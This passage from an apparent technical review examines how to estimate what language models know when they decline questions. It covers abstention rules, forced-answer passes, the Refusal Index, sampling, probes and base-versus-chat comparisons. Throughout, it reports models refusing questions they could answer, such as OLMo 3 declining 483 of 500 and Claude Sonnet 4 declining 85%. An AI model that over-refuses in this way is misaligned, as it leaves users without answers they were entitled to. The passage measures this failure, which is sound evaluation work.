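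The models' decisions on single questions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule may stop answering a question as the threshold rises, but it should not start again at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%. Moon notes that reading a different threshold might change a model's confidence, in which case some of these reversals would be consistent with the rule.

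The wording of the rule affected how often the models declined to answer more than the threshold did. At the same 75% threshold, the models declined 35% of the questions under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. They declined 24% under Kalai and colleagues' original wording, with the penalty corrected to 3, and 55% when a line merely invited them to admit ignorance, with no threshold.

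The small models' lack of knowledge doesn't fully justify how often they declined. If they knew very little, declining almost everything would have been correct at any threshold, which might explain why the figures with the extra line hardly changed. But with that line and a threshold of 50%, the released OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon told it never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right, so about 155 of the non-answers were false refusals. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses, and a 32% average is below the threshold, but a model with a good sense of its own knowledge could have picked out many of the questions it knew.

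Moon also ran a test in which models did not have to judge their own knowledge. The prompt showed the model one of its own answers with a stated probability that it was correct, repeated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, for example, the model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. The twelve models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

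The smaller models did better, scoring 0.182, when the prompt left out the question and answer and described the choice in the abstract. So some of them could apply the rule to a number alone but hardly did so when the prompt showed their own answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the answer shown. But when these two had to decide whether to answer, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed how often they declined by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

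At a threshold of 75%, which sets the penalty at 3, all twelve models scored worse under the plain rule than a model that always abstained. Size can help, though. Among the eight additional models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 points per question more than always abstaining would. It still declined to answer about as often at a 90% threshold as at 50%, so its good score came from knowing more of the answers, not from following the threshold.

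Moon tested no frontier models, so the strongest current models may follow such rules better. Earlier work that Moon cites found that large models did decline more as the threshold rose, though not by the right amount. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. A tester could mistake a high rate of non-answers for obedience to the penalty when the model is reacting to the phrase "I abstain". Moon therefore recommends testing at several thresholds and reporting whether the model's decisions change.

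Training a model on the rule only partly worked. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it on other thresholds. It answered 17% of the questions at a threshold of 30%, but 31% at the stricter 50%. At 75%, asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered from 1% to more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same request also made it answer nearly all of them.

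Another option is to have a program, rather than the model, decide when to abstain. Moon had each model answer every question and then judge whether its answer was true, and used graded examples to convert that judgement into a probability. A program then released only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. It released 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, so raising the threshold reduced the number of answers, as intended. At 50%, this clearly beat asking the model to abstain. But the conversion depends on having graded examples that resemble the test. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure PopQA, the program released too many wrong answers at 75% and scored below a model that never answered.

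## Estimating what a model knows behind its non-answers

An ordinary test leaves out one number that a tester needs in order to estimate stored knowledge. As before, let *c* be the share of questions a model answers correctly and *r* the share it declines. Let *q* now be the share of those declined questions that it would get right if it had to answer. Its accuracy with every question answered, or forced accuracy, is then

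forced accuracy = *c* + *r* × *q*

The hypothetical Model B had stored the answers to 10 of the 50 questions it declined, so *q* is 20%. Its forced accuracy is 30% + 50% × 20% = 40%, which matches the share of answers it had stored.

An ordinary run doesn't show how many of the declined questions a model would get right if it had to answer them, so it gives only a range for forced accuracy. The lower end is the share of questions the model got right, and the upper end adds the share it declined. In SimpleQA results from Pan and colleagues, whose prompts let models decline, GPT-4.1 got 34% right and declined 6%, so its forced accuracy is between 34% and 40%. Claude Sonnet 4 got 9% right and declined 85%, so its forced accuracy is between 9% and 94%.

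GPT-4.1's overall correct-answer rate is almost four times Claude's, but the estimated range for the share of answers it has stored falls entirely within Claude's range, so we can't tell from this run which model has stored more.

### The forced-answer pass

To find *q*, Pan and colleagues ask the declined questions again, as follows:

1. Run the whole test with a prompt that allows the model to decline, and grade each reply as correct, incorrect or declined.
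2. Put only the declined questions to the model again, with a new prompt. It contains ten example questions, all with definite answers, such as "2008" for the year Baleka Mbete became Deputy President of South Africa.
3. In the same prompt, tell the model to reason about the question, give a brief answer and never return "UNANSWERED".
4. Grade the new replies with the same grader, but count a second refusal as wrong.
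5. Add the new correct answers to the earlier ones and divide by the number of questions in the test.

Counting a second refusal as wrong could hide some stored facts. Pan and colleagues say that most models rarely refuse under this prompt, so the effect should usually be small, but a tester should still report how many refusals remain. Lucky guesses have the opposite effect, so forced accuracy can underestimate or overestimate stored knowledge.

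The new prompt might also change how accurately the model answers, as well as how often. To check this, Pan and colleagues compared pairs of prompts and found that the replies had the same grade, right or wrong, on more than 90% of questions. This is only partly reassuring because the check covers only questions that the model answered under both prompts, which leaves out the declined questions that the method is meant to measure. High agreement is also easy to reach on a hard test. If a model got 10% of questions right under each of two prompts, and the two sets of right answers were independent, the grades would still agree on 82% of questions.

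Other forced-answer measurements suggest that models find the questions they decline much harder than the ones they attempt, but can still get some of them right. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B got 10.94% of its declined questions right when forced to answer, compared with 53.84% of those it chose to answer. It could use retrieved documents in this test. Moon's OLMo 3, which had no such documents, got 32% of its declined questions right.

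### The Refusal Index

Forced accuracy estimates how much a model knows. Pan and colleagues use the same two runs to measure how well it chooses which questions to decline. Their Refusal Index is the Spearman rank correlation between the probability that the model declines a question and the probability that its answer would be wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to what it knows.

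A tester who asks each question once never sees these probabilities, only whether the model declined and whether its answer, forced if necessary, was right. That gives a table with four cells. For Claude Sonnet 4, the counts per 100 questions are roughly these (the bottom row is an estimate, explained below):

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by choice | 9 | 6 |
| Declined, then forced to answer | 18 | 67 |

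Pan and colleagues estimate a correlation from four counts using a Gaussian copula, a standard way of modelling how two quantities vary together. Each question has two hidden scores, one for how strongly the model tends to decline it and one for how likely the model is to get it wrong. Both scores follow a bell curve, and their correlation is *ρ*. The model declines when the first score is above a threshold τ_R, and its answer is wrong when the second is above a threshold τ_W.

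The totals fix the thresholds. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given value, then

τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − *r*) and τ_W = Φ⁻¹(forced accuracy)

A program then looks for the *ρ* that makes the four observed counts most likely and converts it to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(*ρ*/2)

The bell curves are an assumption. Pan and colleagues tried three other copulas and found that the Gaussian copula fit best on average. But a single table is a weak test of the shape, because once the totals are fixed, only one cell can vary, and *ρ* can be chosen to match it. A better test is whether the same *ρ* still fits after the prompt changes.

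### Working back to forced accuracy

The SimpleQA table in Pan and colleagues lists the index for each model but not its forced accuracy. The formulas can be run backwards to get it. Under the model, *c* is the share of questions for which both scores are below their thresholds, so

*c* = Φ₂(τ_R, τ_W; *ρ*)

where Φ₂ is the two-variable version of Φ. For Claude Sonnet 4, the index of 0.52 gives a *ρ* of about 0.54, and declining 85% of questions puts τ_R at about −1.04. The value of τ_W that makes *c* equal to 9% is about −0.61, which corresponds to a forced accuracy of about 27%. Claude would therefore have got about 21% of its declined questions right.

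The same calculation gives about 35% for GPT-4.1, so its lead over Claude shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 8. The published 95% interval for Claude's index, 0.45 to 0.60, gives a forced accuracy between 23% and 31%. The uncertainty in the 9% would widen that range.

| Model | Overall correct | Declined | Possible forced accuracy | Refusal Index | Forced accuracy (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
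| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 38–74% | 0.33 | about 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 34–40% | 0.28 | about 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 42% | 19–61% | 0.30 | about 26% |
| Mistral-123B | 19% | 43% | 19–62% | 0.39 | about 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 50% | 16–66% | 0.42 | about 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 9–94% | 0.52 | about 27% |

The last column is calculated from rounded figures, so it could be off by a point or two even if the copula is right. Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest overall correct of the six models, less than half that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two score about the same when every question needs an answer. The correction can also widen a gap, as with Qwen3-235B, which leads GPT-4.1 by 4 points on overall correct and by about 16 on derived forced accuracy.

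These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, but the method still applies. Testers who run the forced-answer pass don't need the copula to find forced accuracy, because they can calculate it directly from the graded replies. It would help if they published forced accuracy next to the index.

### What the index showed across 16 models

Pan and colleagues gave four prompts to five open models. The coefficient of variation across prompts, which is the spread of a score divided by its average, averaged 0.09 for the index, 0.22 for the F-score and 0.31 for overall correct. The index therefore depends much less on the prompt than the usual scores do. For Gemma-3-12B, however, the index's coefficient was 0.23, and the index changed by 42% of its average value between prompts.

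They also compared the index with a measurement that takes more computation, in which they asked each question 100 times and counted how often the model declined. Across models, the index had a correlation of 85% with a standard measure of how well those counts separated right from wrong answers. That was higher than for any other score they tried.

The developer of a model predicted its index better than its size or accuracy did. The share of all questions a model answered correctly explained only about 24% of the variation in the index. The two Claude models had the highest values, both 0.52. Most Qwen models did better than their accuracy would suggest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. Pan and colleagues attribute the differences to training data and methods. This is plausible given how much training can change refusals, but they didn't vary the training themselves.

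No model came near an index of 1. Even Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two best at choosing what to decline, gave about 18 false refusals per 100 questions by the estimate above. A high index therefore doesn't mean that a tester can ignore the declined questions.

The index requires a model that can follow instructions first to decline when unsure and then to answer regardless. It covers refusals due to lack of knowledge, not safety refusals. It also needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to be equally stable. The published intervals are fairly wide, and the one for Gemma-3-12B (−0.07 to 0.19) must contain a mistake, because it excludes the model's index (0.25). The correlation is undefined for a model that never declines, but the published code returns 0, which a reader could mistake for poor judgement.

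### Asking the same question many times

A single forced answer can miss a fact that the model would have produced on another attempt. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) argues that a wrong answer under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, because the right answer may have a low but nonzero probability. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a model's own rare correct answers made it recall those facts reliably, without teaching it new facts.

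Repeated sampling can find correct answers that greedy decoding misses. *Inside-Out* drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or an author. With greedy decoding, the models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average, but at least one of the 1,000 samples was correct for 44.3%.

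The second figure overstates stored knowledge because a model given so many attempts can be right by luck. A model that picked a year at random from the last century would almost certainly hit the right one within 1,000 tries. Requiring a consistent answer reduces this risk. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* samples eight replies and requires more than half of the gradable ones to be right. But a stricter rule also excludes facts that the model recalls only occasionally, so the estimate depends on the threshold the tester chooses.

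Sampling can also miss facts completely. For 9% of the questions in *Inside-Out*, no sampled answer was correct, but a classifier applied to the model's internal states ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. If a chat model tends to decline to answer, many of its samples will be non-answers unless the prompt forces an answer.

### Answer probabilities and internal states

A tester can supply candidate answers and check which ones the model scores higher, instead of relying on its reply. *Inside-Out* pairs right answers with wrong ones and defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. A model's tendency to decline should matter less here, because the method compares answers with each other and not with "I don't know".

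The researchers compared several ways of scoring an answer. The simplest is the probability that the model would write it. For another, called P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability that the model replies "True". A third uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer is right.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, so "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" are both correct, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. With two correct answers and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs to compare:

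| Way of scoring answers | Top-ranked answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe of internal states | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe suggests that Gemma had the relevant information, although a tester who looked only at what it was likely to write would conclude that it didn't know the answer. The difference between the probe and the best of the other methods ranged from an average of 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so a single correction for hidden knowledge wouldn't work.

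Probes can also pick up something other than the fact. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested whether probes that predict correct answers rely on information from the model. The question's wording may be enough, since a mention of a famous film or a recent year makes it simple to classify a question as easy or hard. Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers that used only information about the question, such as its text and topic.

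On a set of 784 questions, the probe of Qwen3-1.7B predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these simple classifiers, a difference within the noise. On obscure facts from before the end of the model's training data, it did slightly worse than the classifiers. The probe of Llama 3.2 3B had an advantage of 21 to 25 points on two public question sets. A probe's accuracy alone is therefore not evidence of stored knowledge, and the result for one model may not hold for another.

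This criticism applies less to *Inside-Out*, where the probe ranks different answers to the same question. The question's wording therefore can't explain the ranking by itself, although some answers may simply look more plausible than others.

A probe may also detect an upcoming refusal rather than whether the model stores the fact. On Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, Kazei could tell upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers 7.4 and 16.3 points better, respectively, than the question alone allowed. Kazei then tried a different kind of forced-answer test, pushing Qwen's internal state away from a direction linked to refusal. This turned most refusals into wrong answers and did not change the correct answers.

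This result doesn't show that refusals hide little knowledge in general. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, so it mostly had nothing to recall. The same experiment on older, obscure facts would be more informative, but Qwen didn't decline any of those questions.

Most of these methods require access to a model's weights or probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their leading models. The version in *Inside-Out* also takes a lot of computation, since it needs many candidate answers per question and a grade for each. For this reason, *Inside-Out* tested no models larger than 9 billion parameters.

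### Giving the model a start

Models can recall some facts if the tester supplies the right context. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* takes a passage from Wikipedia and cuts it off just before the fact. One passage says that the Scottish band Love and Money was formed by three former members of Friends Again "along with bassist", and the model has to continue with Bobby Paterson. A second version of the task keeps the passage but ends with a question. The paper counts the fact as stored if the model passes either version without reasoning first.

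This brings a chat model closer to the way testers question a base model, and it works with models whose weights are secret. The researchers excluded from the grades the few replies that gave no answer or that the grader couldn't verify. The passage makes a large difference for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. When asked directly, it could recall only 63.3% and 84.6% of those stored facts, respectively.

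The method needs the source text, so testers can't simply apply it to an existing list of questions. A long passage might also help a model guess, though the researchers tried to remove facts a model could infer from the context. A full profile of a frontier model costs about $500.

A hint as small as the first token of the right answer can also help. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave that token to 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and let them finish the answer. Across the models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had more than one token.

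Just getting the model to start an answer didn't have this effect. In checks on Llama 3.1, a general opening phrase left accuracy unchanged, and a plausible but wrong first token lowered it. This suggests that forcing a model to begin an answer in place of a non-answer won't recover all the facts it could complete with a better start.

However, the hint gives away part of the answer. A token can be several letters or a whole word, and the first part of an unusual name may leave few possibilities. Sok and colleagues found that the models could also solve most of the corrected questions by reasoning, without the hint, which is better evidence that they had stored the answers. Since the tester must know the right answer to choose the token, the method is useful for diagnosing a model but not for improving its answers in ordinary use.

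### Multiple choice

Multiple choice avoids most non-answers, but it tests whether a model can recognise an answer, which it may do even when it can't produce one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, most models did worse when a question reversed the relation, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. The reversed questions were no harder when the models had four options to choose from.

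Guessing is the obvious drawback. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions with four options each and guesses blindly on the rest. It will get about 15 of the other 60 right and score 55%. A tester can correct for this with

share known = (*k* × score − 1)/(*k* − 1)

where *k* is the number of options. Here that gives (4 × 0.55 − 1)/3, or 40%. But the formula assumes that guesses are blind. If the model can rule out two wrong options on each question it doesn't know, it will score 70%, and the formula will give 60% instead of 40%.

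Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain by ruling out options. They pooled the options from several questions about the same passage or topic into a single list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. The wrong options for each question then included the right answers to the others. With five questions of four options each, pooling lowers the chance of guessing all five right from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million.

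A model that recognises the right answers should do as well on the longer list of options as on ordinary multiple choice, provided no other option also fits the question. Eltahir and colleagues call the drop in accuracy "elimination credit". On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, the drop ranged from 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. When they filled the longer list with unrelated options, all the text models scored at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice, so the length of the list doesn't explain the drop.

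The credit can change which model ranks higher. MMLU-Pro is closer to a closed-book test because its exam questions come without passages, though many need reasoning as well as facts. On ordinary multiple choice, Gemma 4 26B scored 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 69.1%. With pooled options, Gemma fell to 51.8% and Gemini to 59.7%. A tester who used ordinary multiple choice to get around non-answers would have ranked Gemma above Gemini, the reverse of their order with pooled options.

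A model's choice of an option isn't good evidence that it considers the option correct. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from questions and penalized wrong choices. GPT-5-mini, which had scored 97.5% on one set of the original questions, still chose a wrong option 14.4% of the time. Among questions it had reliably answered before, it did so 12.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%.

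Eltahir and colleagues found much higher rates when they deleted right answers from the pooled lists for QuALITY. Seven of the eight open models they ran themselves or through Google's service answered at least 87% of the questions whose right answer was missing, even though the prompt allowed "none". Listing "none of these" as an option in ordinary multiple choice reduced the rate to between 10% and 56% across all eleven text models. But ten of the eleven then declined more of the questions whose right answer was still listed, which brought back the false refusals that multiple choice was supposed to remove.

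## How much of the gap between base and chat models is due to non-answers

On closed-book tests, a base model sometimes gets more questions right than the chat model built from it. The chat model's lower score has at least four possible explanations. An obvious one is that it apologizes instead of answering some questions. A tester can run a further check for each explanation to help tell them apart.

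| Why the chat model scores lower | What a further check would find |
|---|---|
| It declines questions it could answer | It gets many of the declined questions right when it has to answer |
| The grader misses its right answers | A person reading the same replies counts more of them as right |
| The prompt suits the base model better | The chat model's score rises under another prompt, with the same weights |
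| Tuning has made the facts harder to produce | The gap survives all of these corrections |

Suppose exact match gives a base model 45 right answers out of 100 and its chat version 30. A better grader finds 4 more right answers from the chat model and 1 more from the base model, which narrows the gap from 15 to 12. The chat model declined 20 questions and gets 5 of them right when it has to answer, so the gap falls to 7. A more suitable prompt gives the chat model 3 more right answers, which leaves a gap of 4. Non-answers account for 5 of the original 15 points, and the remaining 4 may be facts that tuning made harder for the model to produce. These shares depend slightly on the order of the checks, because a better prompt may also reduce the number of non-answers.

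Two studies, from 2024 and 2026, compare base and chat models directly. Each runs some of these checks, but neither counts non-answers.

### FACT-BENCH

Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, tested 31 models from 10 families, all now long out of date. Their benchmark, FACT-BENCH, turns Wikidata entries into questions, such as which company manufactured the AMC Gremlin. The main comparison uses 2,000 questions that they checked by hand, replacing 201 that were ambiguous or unsupported by Wikipedia.

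Yuan and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, which asked for a concise answer without an explanation and came with zero, one, six or ten worked examples. They scored each reply by exact match and by whether it contained the right answer ("contains").

| Model family | Examples | Exact match, base | Exact match, chat | Contains, base | Contains, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 40.75 | 27.20 | 42.60 | 30.75 |
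| Falcon-180B | 10 | 53.45 | 49.30 | 55.00 | 51.60 |
| LLaMA-33B (chat version: Vicuna) | 10 | 48.90 | 44.00 | 51.10 | 48.05 |
| LLaMA-33B (chat version: Vicuna) | 0 | 27.25 | 34.30 | 46.55 | 44.15 |
| Falcon-40B | 10 | 42.25 | 40.00 | 43.80 | 41.85 |
| Falcon-40B | 1 | 39.10 | 38.85 | 40.50 | 40.75 |
| Falcon-40B | 0 | 26.55 | 21.95 | 30.90 | 40.25 |

With ten examples, the base models in the table score higher on both measures. Wording explains some of the gap. For LLaMA-33B and Vicuna, it shrinks from 4.9 points under exact match to about 3 under "contains". For Mistral-7B, it falls only from 13.6 to 11.9, so most of that gap must have another cause.

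Without examples in the prompt, exact match understates the knowledge of base models instead, because they tend to keep writing after the answer and exact match marks the whole reply wrong. LLaMA-65B scored 35.25 by exact match but 49.20 by "contains". The chat version of LLaMA-33B scored 7 points above the base model by exact match but 2 points below it by "contains". A tester who used only exact match and gave no examples would have concluded that tuning had improved the model's knowledge.

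Yuan and colleagues conclude that base models consistently outperform their tuned counterparts, on every measure when the prompt has examples and on "contains" when it has none. Their own results for Falcon-40B contradict this. Without examples, its chat version scored more than 9 points higher on "contains", and with one example it was still slightly ahead. (FLAN-UL2, a tuned version of Google's UL2, also beat its base model by exact match with ten examples, by 0.4 points.)

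The Falcon-40B result is mostly an effect of the prompt. A single example raised the base model's "contains" score from 30.90 to 40.50 but hardly changed the chat version's. Mistral-7B shows a similar pattern with the opposite outcome. Its two versions tied at about 29% without examples, but one example raised the base model to 39.80 and the chat version to only 30.05. The size of the apparent loss from tuning Mistral therefore depends on whether the prompt includes an example. Plain-text examples may suit a base model better than a model trained on conversations.

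### Did the FACT-BENCH models decline?

Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the models declined, and an apology counts as wrong under all their measures. The published scores therefore can't show what share of the gap comes from non-answers.

A rough calculation suggests that non-answers explain little of the gap. To account for the whole "contains" gap for Mistral-7B, the chat version would have had to decline at least 12% of the questions, even if it knew the answer to every one it declined. If it could have answered 32% of the declined questions correctly, as OLMo 3 did when Moon forced it to answer, it would have had to decline about 37% of all questions. That seems too many, because the prompt never mentions declining and gives ten examples with definite answers, much like the prompts testers use to force an answer.

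Another experiment in the same study shows that a model can lose recall without learning to give non-answers. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of LLaMA-7B on 5,000 FACT-BENCH questions, each paired with its short, correct answer. Without examples in the prompt, the model's exact-match score rose from 14.65 to 28.75 because it had learned the format, but its "contains" score fell from 35.20 to 29.85.

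Shorter replies have fewer chances to contain the answer, which might explain some of the drop but probably not all of it, because the base model scored 36.75 on "contains" when ten examples led it to reply briefly. The choice of training facts also mattered. LLaMA-7B scored 33.85 after fine-tuning on 2,500 facts that the base model already got right, and 28.75 after fine-tuning on facts it had got wrong. Yuan and colleagues take this as support for the idea that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make things up.

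Graders and prompts can also produce large gaps outside factual recall. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that the base version of Qwen3-14B led its chat version by 10.8 points on a set of maths problems under one grader, but by 0.8 under another. On simpler word problems, the base version of LLaMA3-70B led by about 33 points when the prompt had no examples and by 4 when it had eight. They sampled answers from base and chat models in different ways, so these gaps don't cleanly measure the effect of tuning. But a gap that nearly disappears under another grader or prompt isn't evidence that the chat model lost ability.

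### The instruction tax and its scorer

Khalil and Mourad, whose Vygozero prompt opened this comparison, use the term "instruction tax" for the recall that a model loses through tuning. They measured it with their entry to LM-KBC 2026, a contest in building a knowledge base from a language model alone. Each system receives a subject and a relation and must return every correct answer (AKBC, 2026). For "Dominican Republic" and "shares a land border with", the complete answer is Haiti. For Mauritius, an island, the correct answer is an empty list.

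Teams could use open models with up to 32 billion parameters in total, without search or further training. The six relations cover land borders, the city where a person died, the stock exchanges where a company trades, the winners of an award, the area of a place and the capacity of a venue. For areas and capacities, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference figure.

The scorer compares the list a system returns with the reference list, one row at a time:

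- If both lists are empty, the row scores 1.
- If only one of them is empty, it scores 0.
- Otherwise it scores 2*T*/(*S* + *G*), where *S* is the number of answers returned, *G* the number in the reference list and *T* the number that match.

A system that names one of a company's two stock exchanges, and nothing else, scores 2/3 for that row. Nearly a fifth of the rows have no answer, so a system that returned an empty list for every row would score almost 0.20. The organisers' baseline, which never returns an empty list, scored 0.296.

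This rule gives credit for a non-answer only when no answer exists. It scores an empty list the same way whether the system is confident that there is no answer or can't recall one. The score therefore reflects both how well a system recalls facts and how well it judges when there is nothing to recall.

### Gemma 3 as a base model and as a chat model

Khalil and Mourad's best system used the base version of Google's Gemma-3-27B. They gave it unfinished sentences to complete, sampled 64 to 256 completions per row, and kept the answers that recurred often enough. For areas and capacities, the system grouped figures within 5% of each other and took the median of the largest group. For the other relations, it returned an empty list if no answer recurred often enough.

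This base-model system scored 0.684, while their best system using the chat version of the same model scored 0.568. The base system led on all six relations, by 0.203 for areas and 0.156 for capacities but only 0.012 for land borders.

About two-thirds of the overall difference comes from areas and capacities, where every row has an answer and an empty list always scores 0. Leaving rows blank can't have helped the base system there, but it might have helped on the other relations. The base system returned an empty list for 89% of the rows that had no answer, but 28% of its empty lists were on rows that did have one. Khalil and Mourad don't give these figures for the chat system, so it isn't clear whether it left too many rows blank or too few.

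The chat system had to answer in a structured data format, so it couldn't apologise in prose. It also followed a different procedure, in which it received varied hints, such as going round a country's borders clockwise, and then judged each candidate answer with a yes or no. A statistical model used these judgements to choose the final list. The difference of 0.116 therefore combines the effects of the weights, the prompt and all later processing of the samples.

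Khalil and Mourad ran the completion system on the base and chat versions of four models to isolate the effect of the weights. In a smaller test, they asked each model for 100 areas in several wordings and sampled 8 to 12 answers.

| Model family | Contest score lost with chat weights | Most common answer right: base | Most common answer right: chat weights, chat prompt | Most common answer right: chat weights, completion prompt | Right answer in any sample: base, then chat |
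|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.085 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95, 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.085 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84, 0.47 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.016 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90, 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.000 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82, 0.77 |

(Only the contest score covers all six relations. For the last column, the paper's table says that the chat version received a chat prompt, while the text says it received the same completion prompt as the base model.)

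For Gemma-3-27B, changing only the weights lowers the score by 0.085, roughly three-quarters of the full difference. The prompt and the rest of the procedure account for the remaining 0.03 or so. But the two other families lost little or nothing on the contest score, and Mistral-Nemo's loss of 0.016 is small enough to be noise. On this evidence, the loss comes from how Google tuned Gemma 3 rather than from chat tuning in general. Khalil and Mourad acknowledge that it depends on the tuning process and that four families are too few to say how widely it applies.

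The area test also gives some indirect evidence that apologies are not the main cause of the low scores for Gemma 3's chat weights. Chat prompts tend to bring out apologies, while the completion prompt, a list of finished sentences followed by an unfinished one, discourages them. If apologies were the main cause, the completion prompt should have raised the scores, but they fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.58 for the larger model and from 0.37 to 0.32 for the smaller. All four figures are somewhat too high because the best wording was chosen and scored on the same 100 questions, but that doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

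### Forgotten or only less likely?

Khalil and Mourad conclude from the area test that the tuned model "forgot facts it learned". Their main evidence is the last column of the table, where the share of questions with a right answer in at least one sample fell from 0.95 to 0.69 for Gemma-3-27B. Choosing better among the samples therefore could not have closed the gap.

This shows that the right answers became rarer, but the model may still be able to give them. If a model gives the right answer with a probability of 25%, at least one of ten samples will be right 94% of the time. If tuning lowers that probability to 2%, at least one will be right only 18% of the time. Most sets of ten samples would then lack the right answer, though a tester who drew several hundred would probably find it. *Inside-Out* drew 1,000 answers per question and found many right ones that the model never gave by default.

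Discarded samples make the figure harder to interpret. When the contest system handles areas and capacities, it drops any output it can't read as a number, which would include an apology. If seven of ten samples were apologies, a fact with a 25% chance of appearing in each of the other three would turn up at least once only 58% of the time. Khalil and Mourad don't report how many outputs they discarded or how many were non-answers. The similar scores under both prompts suggest that there weren't many, and publishing the count would be an easy way to check.

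*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives another reason to hesitate before calling the facts forgotten. It shows that a missing answer from Gemma 3, the same model family, is often a failure of recall. As the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share they had stored but couldn't recall without reasoning rose to as much as 40%. The study doesn't compare base models with chat models, so it can't show whether tuning caused the failures.

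### Does tuning change only style?

Most of the chat models in FACT-BENCH scored lower than their base models even when the prompt showed what format to use and the grader tolerated extra words. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by tuning. They also say that FACT-BENCH confirms the best-known argument against forgetting, which comes from LIMA, a 2023 paper by Chunting Zhou and colleagues. As Yuan and colleagues summarise it, a model learns most of its knowledge in pretraining, and tuning only helps with the style and format of its replies. An alignment tax is hard to reconcile with this view, because if tuning changed only style, a chat model should score as well as its base model under those conditions.

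Two studies from 2026 found that much of an apparent loss of knowledge can be a failure to express it. *Knowing but Not Saying* fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.03 to 43.95. Its score on non-medical multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 64.82 to 65.51. On a matched set of facts, the model's exact-match score for written answers fell by about 19 points, but it could still pick the answer from a list about as well as before. When the model was fed the correct answer, the answer's first token still ranked at or near the top of its predictions.

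The researchers then classified 300 of the answers that had turned from right to wrong. In 77.3% of cases, the reply was too long or in the wrong format for exact match. The other 22.7% included non-answers, wrong names and valid answers that the grader had rejected, so non-answers caused less than a quarter of these failures. A prompt with four examples recovered most of the 300. However, the training was narrowly medical and did not aim to produce a general assistant or teach the model to decline. A chat model trained on many examples of "I don't know" could have a very different mix of failures.

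*InstructReplay* (2026) reports a similar split in small chat models that researchers fine-tuned on new facts. Scores collapsed on tests that required written replies, and the replies became shorter. But scores barely moved on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the researchers scored by comparing the probabilities of the options instead of asking for a reply. Adding about ten thousand general instructions, with answers from the original model, to the fine-tuning data largely prevented the damage.

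Stable multiple-choice scores rule out the simplest kind of forgetting, in which tuning erases the facts altogether. Some loss is still possible, because a model may be able to pick the right answer from a list when it can no longer produce it unaided.

### Evidence of a loss without apologies

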